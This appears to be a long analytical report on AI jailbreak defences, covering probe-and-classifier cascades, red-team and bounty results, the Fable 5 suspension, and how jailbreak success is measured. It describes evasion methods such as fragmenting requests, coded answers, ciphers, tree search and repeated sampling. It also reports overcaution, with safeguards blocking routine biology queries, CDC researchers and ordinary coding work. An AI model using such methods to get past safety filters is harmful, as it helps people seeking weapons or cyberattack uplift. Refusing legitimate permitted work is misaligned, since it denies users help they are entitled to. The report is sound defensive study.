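Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past the original pair of classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters a harmful request in fragments through a long and otherwise harmless text, and has the model put it back together. The input classifier sees only the fragments. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in coded language. The output classifier sees an innocent-looking answer, because it has no access to the request that explains the code. (Both tend to make the model's answers less accurate, by amounts that vary greatly.)

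The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It checks the request first, then checks again after each batch of words the model writes. Fragments often become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them, and coded language is easier to spot next to the instructions that set it up. But the exchange classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced, and the new system cost about 50 percent more to run.

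To cut this cost, the researchers screened all traffic with something much cheaper and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final system the cheap screen is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own activations. At each token (a word or part of a word) it computes a score:

z = w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training. A high score means the exchange is probably harmful. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, which uses Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

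The probe was hard to train because each example has a single label for the whole exchange, while the probe must score an answer as it is being written. Two conversations can open identically and only one turn harmful later, so ordinary training would push the probe to give their shared opening an intermediate score. The researchers instead gave most weight to the points the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so it isn't penalized for giving a harmless opening a low score. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

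If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier evaluates the exchange and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55 percent and the classifier's at 45 percent. Otherwise the system uses only the probe's score. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic, so more than 99 percent of the exchanges the probe flagged would still have gone through.

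### How much better is it?

Outside testers attacked four designs in turn, looking for a technique that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of expected points. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as one from an unprotected model. The researchers called a technique a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

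| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute. The paper's headline figure of a fortyfold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four, but the saving is still almost thirtyfold relative to the original pair. This matters for safety because a developer is more likely to screen all its traffic if screening takes little compute.

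The improvement in false refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported for the first version in 2025. But their rebuilt version of the original design had a rate of 0.073 percent, so most of the drop came before they added the new ideas. Two of the final system's predecessors also refused less often than it does. These rates include correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, and they are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens.

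The evidence of greater robustness is even weaker, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the original design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the bounty rules and questions changed partway through. All three newer designs had lower rates than the original, so a real improvement is likely, but we can't tell from the table which of the three is hardest to break.

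The time testers took to find a bypass is a rough measure of the effort involved. On the original design, they found four techniques that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. On the exchange classifier, they found one, which took 100 hours. On the final system, they found none in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. The single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

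According to a footnote in the paper, the bounty hunters also found no technique that got all eight questions answered on the two-classifier sequence, but expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that a system would hold against the best attackers.

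### Why layers help, and when they fail together

Suppose two filters each miss 5 percent of attacks, and either can block an answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.25 percent of attacks get past both. If they make the same mistakes, 5 percent do, the same as with one filter.

Real filters fall in between. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than combining two classifiers. This is probably because the probe works from what the model computes about a request, while the separate classifiers work from the text, so a disguise that gets past one may not get past the other.

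However, the layers can fail together. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of synthetic examples, so they can all miss a type of attack that those examples don't include. The larger classifier also checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score below the threshold gets past both. The threshold is set low to reduce this risk, so the probe sends the larger classifier a hundred times more traffic than the system refuses.

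An attacker who adapts also searches for the cases where every layer fails. Even if the misses were unrelated, one attack in 400 would succeed in the example above, and someone who can try thousands of different ideas could find one. Layers that act at different times are harder to defeat this way. For instance, a developer who reviews accounts afterwards can notice thousands of failed attempts even if every filter missed the one that worked.

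### Expert time from minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and about seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The institute still broke every system it tested.

A safeguard that takes experts hours to bypass is a real obstacle for a casual user or an impatient criminal, but only a minor one for a government or a well-funded group. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, other people may be able to use it without repeating the work.

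The institute's later results on cybersecurity look similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the result.

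### How GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

OpenAI released the next generation, GPT-5.6, in July 2026 with more protection. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safety training, scanning of some conversations, and automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. The two larger models also have classifiers that read the model's activations and can interrupt an answer. The company says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, equivalent to about 80 years on a single chip.

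The UK institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of the system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

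Within a week of the launch, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's test, which used only static attacks. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The institute's experts could adapt their attacks, and they tested earlier, before OpenAI had blocked the techniques they reported. They also concentrated on long cyber tasks, whereas FAR.AI sent written requests in five subjects.

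Little of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to jailbreaks seems to come from better refusal training. When OpenAI removed the outer safeguards and tested the model alone against jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation, the model did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls that evaluation a work in progress, but if the result is right, GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance depends heavily on those outer safeguards.

OpenAI's case for releasing the model allows for some safeguards to fail. The company argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps. It is less worried about a single answer getting past one safeguard, because an attacker who needs repeated help will keep meeting refusals and may lose the account. This argument is sensible for narrow jailbreaks, but much less reassuring for a universal jailbreak that lasts through a long task, because the attacker then meets few refusals. OpenAI then has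 to rely on noticing the activity and closing the account in time.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to a leading AI product being taken off the market for over two weeks. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to date. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

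Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), citing Politico's reporting, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, but did not persuade them. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter placing export controls on both models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to every foreign national inside it.

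Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic's description of the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic also said, in a statement carried by Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt the release of new models. That is hardly an exaggeration, since the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

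Officials described the events differently. One told Axios that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, though Anthropic says the report concerned Fable 5. The same official said that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. Fortune also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was for this.

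Whether the jailbreak was narrow mattered less to the first official's reasoning than Anthropic assumed. If the official was worried about what the underlying model could do in the wrong hands, even a minor bypass would be alarming, as a sign that a worse one might follow. Fixing a single technique would not remove that worry, yet the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had done so. Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had already returned to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June.

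### What the repair established

Anthropic tested the reported technique during the suspension and found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already available. This is strong evidence that the bypass did little harm, although it comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from that conclusion. The tests are much weaker evidence about whether a similar technique could unlock something that only Fable 5 can do.

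The company then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The protection depends heavily on this second claim, because a persistent user could reach those cases by trying again.

The 99 percent figure applies to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". It shows that Anthropic could reproduce the flaw and stop it, which doesn't happen with many reported bypasses. It does not measure how well the model resists other techniques, or even close variations on this one. Anthropic aimed the classifier at the behaviour in the report, so it should catch more variations than a filter on the wording would. A useful test of the repair would be to give new testers the original technique and ask them to find a variation that works. Anthropic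 says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and considers them extraordinarily strong, but the statement gives no figures from those tests.

Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier, an example of the broader kind of repair, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists this among the main consequences of the affair. Anthropic has not said how much more often it happens, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the repair was worthwhile, particularly since the behaviour it blocks was, by Anthropic's own account, routine defensive work.

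### Bounties and disclosure

Developers want to hear about a jailbreak before the public or the government does, and a bounty gives people a reason to tell them. In the trials of Constitutional Classifiers, the developer set the questions and the threshold for success, and paid those who reached it. Such trials produce a count of failed attempts, which hobbyists' posts rarely include. But the developer decides what counts as success, and testers who can sell a technique elsewhere, or want to use it, may choose not to take part.

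Developers respond to a reported jailbreak in much the same way whether or not they pay for the report. OpenAI says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, blocks them and tests again. The developer has to reproduce the jailbreak first to find out which layer failed. A jailbreak that persuades the model may require new training, while one that a classifier misses may require new examples or a revised rule.

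After the suspension, Anthropic launched its programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws. It also promised to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock, to counter the most severe jailbreaks immediately, and to notify the government quickly of significant ones. Government partners are also to receive the new safeguards so they can test them independently.

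These arrangements address a gap that the suspension exposed. Amazon's researchers had a reproducible finding, but the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious it was, and they reached opposite conclusions within days. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could help by focusing disagreements on specific points, such as whether weaker models can do the same thing. Each grade would still need supporting evidence, which would be more convincing if it did not always come from the developer.

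### What legitimate users pay

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal". It later explained that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. People with ordinary questions about lab results or symptoms got a weaker model instead.

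In August 2026, the rewritten constitution reduced these switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Requests that could serve either medicine or weapons, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic says Fable 5 is unsuitable for professional biology research. The line between the two uses is hard to draw. For example, the company notes that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

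The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports a more troubling case in which Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The article gives the case a single sentence, with no details of the model, the requests or the delay, so readers cannot tell how much the refusals hampered the response. But the case shows that strict safeguards can block legitimate researchers whose work closely resembles the misuse they are meant to prevent.

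This kind of failure doesn't show up in average refusal rates. If a filter refuses 0.05 percent of all conversations, and all those refusals fall on the one conversation in 500 that concerns biology, it refuses a quarter of biology conversations. Cunningham and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they tested the probe by itself, which flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A refusal rate for working biologists would be far more informative than one for the general public.

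Sending a blocked request to a weaker model is better for the user than refusing it, and OpenAI similarly lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The difference in capability hardly matters for a homework question, but a researcher with a difficult problem needs the stronger model.

A reported fall in false refusals can also reflect a change in what the developer allows. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newest cyber safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives, partly because users may now ask Fable 5.1 to discover software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Three months earlier, Amazon's researchers had caused alarm in Washington largely by getting Fable 5 to discover vulnerabilities. Anthropic would now allow a tester to repeat that part of their work on Fable 5.1.

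The suspension itself harmed defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that broad limits on non-US citizens can slow software patching, divide security teams and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

Better classifiers alone cannot solve the CDC researchers' problem, because a skilled attacker can send the same words, so the developer needs to know who is asking. Anthropic has therefore started a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to some of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. Checking users in advance shifts some of the work from the filter to the people who approve applications. It also gives attackers a new target, because a verified account that is stolen or borrowed comes with weaker safeguards. Verification takes time, which a public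 health agency may not have at the start of an outbreak unless its staff have already enrolled.

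## Is the output of a bypass useful to someone who means harm?

During the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic argued that the reported jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, because weaker models could do the same work. A company can make that argument even when its assistant has plainly complied, because compliance is only one of four things that decide whether a bypass is useful:

1. Did the assistant comply?
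2. Is its answer correct?
3. Is the answer complete enough to act on?
4. Does it add to what a search would have found?

Suppose somebody persuades an assistant to explain how to open a certain model of safe. The assistant may describe the wrong lock or leave out the hardest step. Even a correct and complete answer adds little if the manufacturer's service manual is online.

Many jailbreak benchmarks count an answer as a success if it is relevant and isn't a refusal. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, applied a stricter test, using a program that splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources, checks their order, and judges whether somebody could follow the result. On three of four public benchmarks, the program rejected 22.1 to 51.0 percent of the sampled answers previously labelled as successes.

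Those figures are rough. The program also accepted 42.2 percent of a set of deliberately misleading answers that models gave instead of refusing, so it misses many errors. It may also reject correct answers that nobody has published online, because it relies on web sources to confirm each step. Those answers would add the most to what a user could find by searching.

### Early jailbreaks often gave poor answers

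In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce a published 43 percent success rate for bypassing GPT-4's safeguards just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and several other well-known techniques did little better.

They therefore built a score that gives no credit for an empty answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

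Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. Most of the 37 techniques tested scored low, usually far below what their inventors had claimed.

To find out why, Souly and colleagues tested models' ability to answer separately from their willingness. They sent the altered requests to a model without refusal training, which would have answered anyway, and gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions altered with the same techniques. In both experiments, the techniques that best overcame refusals tended to damage the answers most. Notable exceptions included two techniques in which a second language model rewrites the request.

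Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured whether jailbroken answers were correct. It is hard to mark an answer about weapons, so they mostly trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that a model loses:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

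Refusals don't count towards the jailbroken accuracy, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers that got through. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent across eight techniques, and techniques with similar success rates could have very different taxes.

Rewriting by a second language model caused some of the largest losses in accuracy, although Souly and colleagues had given high ratings to answers obtained that way. This may be because their score is higher for specific and convincing answers, and a wrong answer can be both. Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. At the time, a developer could reasonably hope that a jailbreak strong enough to work would also degrade the answer.

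### Stronger models lose less

That hope looks much weaker after a May 2026 study by Anthropic's researchers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, testing the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both in its standard setting and at maximum thinking effort. Twenty of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters or red-teaming organisations, and most of the rest from published research. Nineteen used ciphers, and the others used methods such as role-play, false instructions and machine-generated strings of text.

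The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five tests: graduate-level science, biosecurity knowledge, virology, laboratory protocols, and cloning, which here means assembling pieces of DNA. This table shows average accuracy without and with a jailbreak on two of the tests, and the average share of accuracy lost over all five:

| Model | Graduate science | Cloning | Average loss, all five tests |
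|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

(The study states the first and last averages. The other four follow from its accuracy figures by the same calculation.)

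An attacker cares more about how accurate a jailbroken model is than about how much accuracy the jailbreak removed. At maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. About two thirds of the accuracy Opus 4.6 still lost was on the cloning questions, and without them its average loss would have been about 3.5 percent.

The loss in performance also depended on the jailbreak. Stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and simple ciphers had almost no effect on their performance. A few elaborate ciphers remained hard for every model. In general, jailbreaks that added more text to the request lowered performance more, especially on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

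Zhu and colleagues also tested the 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's current classifiers, using 25 harmful biology requests, and most didn't get past them. Some elaborate ciphers evaded the classifiers 52 to 92 percent of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in February 2026. It evaded the classifiers 92 to 100 percent of the time and reduced the accuracy of the three models that have this protection by less than 5 percent. Accuracy probably fell so little because the attack leaves the question in plain language, so the model has nothing to decode.

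Zhu and colleagues disagree with Nikolić and colleagues on whether jailbreaks reduce answer quality less in stronger models, but the two studies tested different techniques. Zhu and colleagues left out jailbreaks that need a second language model to rewrite the request, which were among those that reduced answer quality most in the earlier study. Franco's tree search against Opus 4.8 and the Fable models was of this kind, so it remains unclear how good the answers from those bypasses were.

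The study may also understate the losses an attacker would see. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the most accurate one. An attacker has no answer key to make that choice, though he could tune his approach on harmless questions. Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model's answer is correct, which is weak evidence of whether it would write a complete plan.

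Longer tasks may be harder to do under a jailbreak. In a preliminary test on 30 open-ended biology tasks, nine jailbreaks reduced the score of an agent running a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by 40 percent on average. But the researchers had adapted these jailbreaks from ones made for single questions, and a more careful attacker might lose less performance.

The study covers only Anthropic's models, but its conclusion is easier to believe because it is inconvenient for the company. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe to release.

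### What an assistant adds to a search

Companies often respond to a reported bypass by saying that the information is already public, as Google did about Gemini's answers in *Killer Apps*. If that is true, the bypass may not make an attacker any more capable of causing harm. For example, Souly and colleagues chose test questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. A jailbreak could get a perfect score on those questions without giving an attacker anything they couldn't soon have found themselves.

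The usual reply is that public facts still take work to use. Someone has to know which facts to look for, judge which sources are right, and put the steps in order. An assistant can do much of this in minutes, and it may suggest an approach that the user would not have thought to search for. GAO made the same argument but did not compare people who had AI with people who didn't.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on a range of difficult computer-based problems, some with AI and some with only the internet. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it, or about three and a half times as high. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

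One result supports the idea that much of AI's benefit lies in finding and selecting public information. For a long virology problem, every participant received the published paper that described the relevant method. People with AI scored 53.4 percent and people without it scored 58.2 percent, a difference too small to mean much. The evidence is imperfect because the participants' instructions accidentally lacked a section and the models refused some requests. But if AI helps most when people don't know where to look, the fact that information is already online is a weak reason to think a bypass is harmless.

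In the AI group, 89.6 percent of participants gave no sign of difficulty in getting around safeguards. This is weaker evidence that the safeguards were easy to bypass than it seems, because participants who never met a refusal would have had nothing to report, and the models date from mid-2025.

### From answers to laboratory work

A person who gets good answers from an AI assistant may still be unable to carry them out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and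 OpenAI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, cloning and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The study did not test bypasses, because the models ran without safety classifiers. The AI group therefore had easier access to answers than an attacker who must first get past those classifiers, and nearly all of them still failed to complete the tasks.

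With so few successes, the trial can't show that AI made no difference. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or made it more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

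The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is suggestive at best.

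One explanation for the poor results is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also made mistakes. In the cloning task, the AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things, because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reanalysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found frequent incorrect advice.

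It matters which explanation is right because better models can correct bad advice but can't as easily supply manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the advice became more accurate from the mid-2025 models to the 2026 ones. If so, the trial may understate what a novice could do with a current model, and only repeating the experiment would show by how much.

Current models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five models the records from 20 real research decisions and asked for the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the criteria. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so a different but sensible choice could lose marks. One-sentence hints showed that the models had knowledge they had failed to use. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice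 usually couldn't, so the same bypass may be more useful to someone with training.

Developers have had to choose safeguards without knowing for certain how much their models help people who mean harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial doesn't rule that out either, because its confidence interval includes the possibility that a novice's chance of success more than doubles.

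Its result also doesn't necessarily apply to subjects that need less manual skill. A person can use a map of a school immediately, and an AI agent may be able to carry out some steps of a cyberattack itself.

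## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Jailbreak studies differ in more than whether an answer has to be useful. Franco's tree search succeeded on 8.52 percent of requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Galisai and colleagues, who rewrote requests in literary and scholarly styles, got unsafe answers from the older Opus 4.6 15.6 percent of the time. These figures are not evidence that Anthropic's models became more robust or that literary styles work better than tree search, because the two studies used different requests and allowed different numbers of tries. Their judging rules also pushed the rates in opposite directions. Franco required four of five judges to agree that an answer was harmful, while Galisai and colleagues told their judges to count doubtful answers as unsafe.

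### What goes into the number

An attack success rate depends on five things:

1. the requests, including how the testers chose them
2. the system and its settings, such as its reasoning level, its filters and how randomly it picks its words
3. the number of attempts allowed for each request
4. the rule for combining those attempts into one result
5. the judge that decides whether an answer counts as a bypass

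The fourth is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a tester tries ten requests ten times each, and each request succeeds exactly once. Ten percent of the answers are bypasses, but the attack has succeeded on 100 percent of the requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the second way of counting as a common one:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful answer within *K* attempts / all requests

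The name is therefore misleading, since the figure usually gives the share of an attacker's goals that succeed and not the share of attacks.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains when attack success rates can be compared, starting with an example from medicine. In a trial, 65 percent of patients survive on a new treatment and 40 percent on the standard one. If the first figure were for survival after two years and the second for survival after three, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part.

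Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack, under stated conditions, gets an actually harmful answer to a certain kind of request. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a sound measurement of its own probability (measurement validity). A larger sample doesn't fix a failure of either condition. They therefore want researchers to define what counts as success, which requests the conclusions are meant to cover, and what the attacker knows and can do.

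Requests that aren't harmful can break the second condition. One well-known comparison of jailbreaks used 160 requests meant to violate large AI companies' usage policies, including a question about how to use adult dating apps. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly acceptable. A model that answers harmless requests gets a higher "attack success rate" even though no safeguard has failed. This may partly explain why models in that comparison complied with 31 to 52 percent of the requests without any jailbreak.

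These conditions apply only to claims that one system is safer or one attack is stronger than another. A tester who wants to show that a failure is possible, as GAO did, doesn't need a success rate.

### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Even two rates from the same study can fail the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 study whose new method scored 89 percent on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, while an older method scored 31 percent. For each request, the new method sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings and picked the most promising of the 392, whereas the older method sampled one answer.

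That difference alone could account for most of the gap. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being a bypass, the chance of at least one in 392 is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

So an attack that nearly always fails can score 98 percent if the rules allow enough tries.

The 2023 study had attributed some of its success to the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each request under every setting. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed at about 20 percent, except at the most random settings. The chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose steadily with randomness. More random settings made the answers more varied, which helps only an attacker who gets many tries.

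They also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the request. They sent the 160 requests to a small version of Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random setting, and got at least one apparent success on 83 percent of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88 percent on that model with a similar number of tries, but the judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little. Many of the requests were barely harmful, which makes the 83 percent a poor measure of how dangerous the model was. But the jailbreaks were tested on the same requests, so the result is still good evidence that most of them added little to repeated asking.

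### Why attempts are not independent

Real attempts differ in their chance of success and affect each other, but the formula above assumes that they don't.

Requests differ in difficulty. If every request had an independent 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, 98 percent of requests would succeed at least once in 392 attempts. A model that always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the other 99 has the same average success rate per attempt, but only 1 percent of requests succeed after 392 attempts. Most real models fall somewhere between these two cases. For the same average rate, differences between requests can only lower the result, because extra attempts are wasted on requests that have already succeeded or never will.

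*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by giving each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the curve's two parameters, α and β, to a few attempts per request and use it to predict the result of many. Under such a model, the expected success rate after *N* attempts is

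1 − B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, for example, the average chance is again 1 percent per attempt, but most of it belongs to a few easy requests. After 392 attempts the expected rate is about 31 percent, less than a third of what the simple formula gives.

Attempts on the same request are not independent. An attacker can learn from refusals, and near-copies of a prompt tend to fail together. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor basis for predicting the rate for a hundred, and the prediction could be too high or too low.

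### What happens under equal budgets

Comparing attack success rates is safer when they are measured with the same number of attempts for every attack. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 published attacks, counting each answer from the target model as one call. They recorded success at every call limit up to 100 for the methods that could produce enough prompts.

The attacks' rankings changed with the number of calls allowed and with the target model. One attack was a tree search similar to Franco's, and another made random changes to a prompt and kept trying. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, tree search had the higher success rate after 5 calls (60.5 percent to 43.5 percent) but the lower one after 100 (91.5 percent to 96.0 percent). On GPT-4o, tree search still had the higher rate after 100 calls (85.0 percent to 54.5 percent).

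Simple methods did surprisingly well. Averaged over five models, random changes succeeded on 81.3 percent of requests within 100 calls, better than six of the seven methods that use a second language model to write their prompts. The models were mostly small or old, so these rates are weak evidence about current commercial assistants, but they show that an attack's complexity is a poor guide to its strength.

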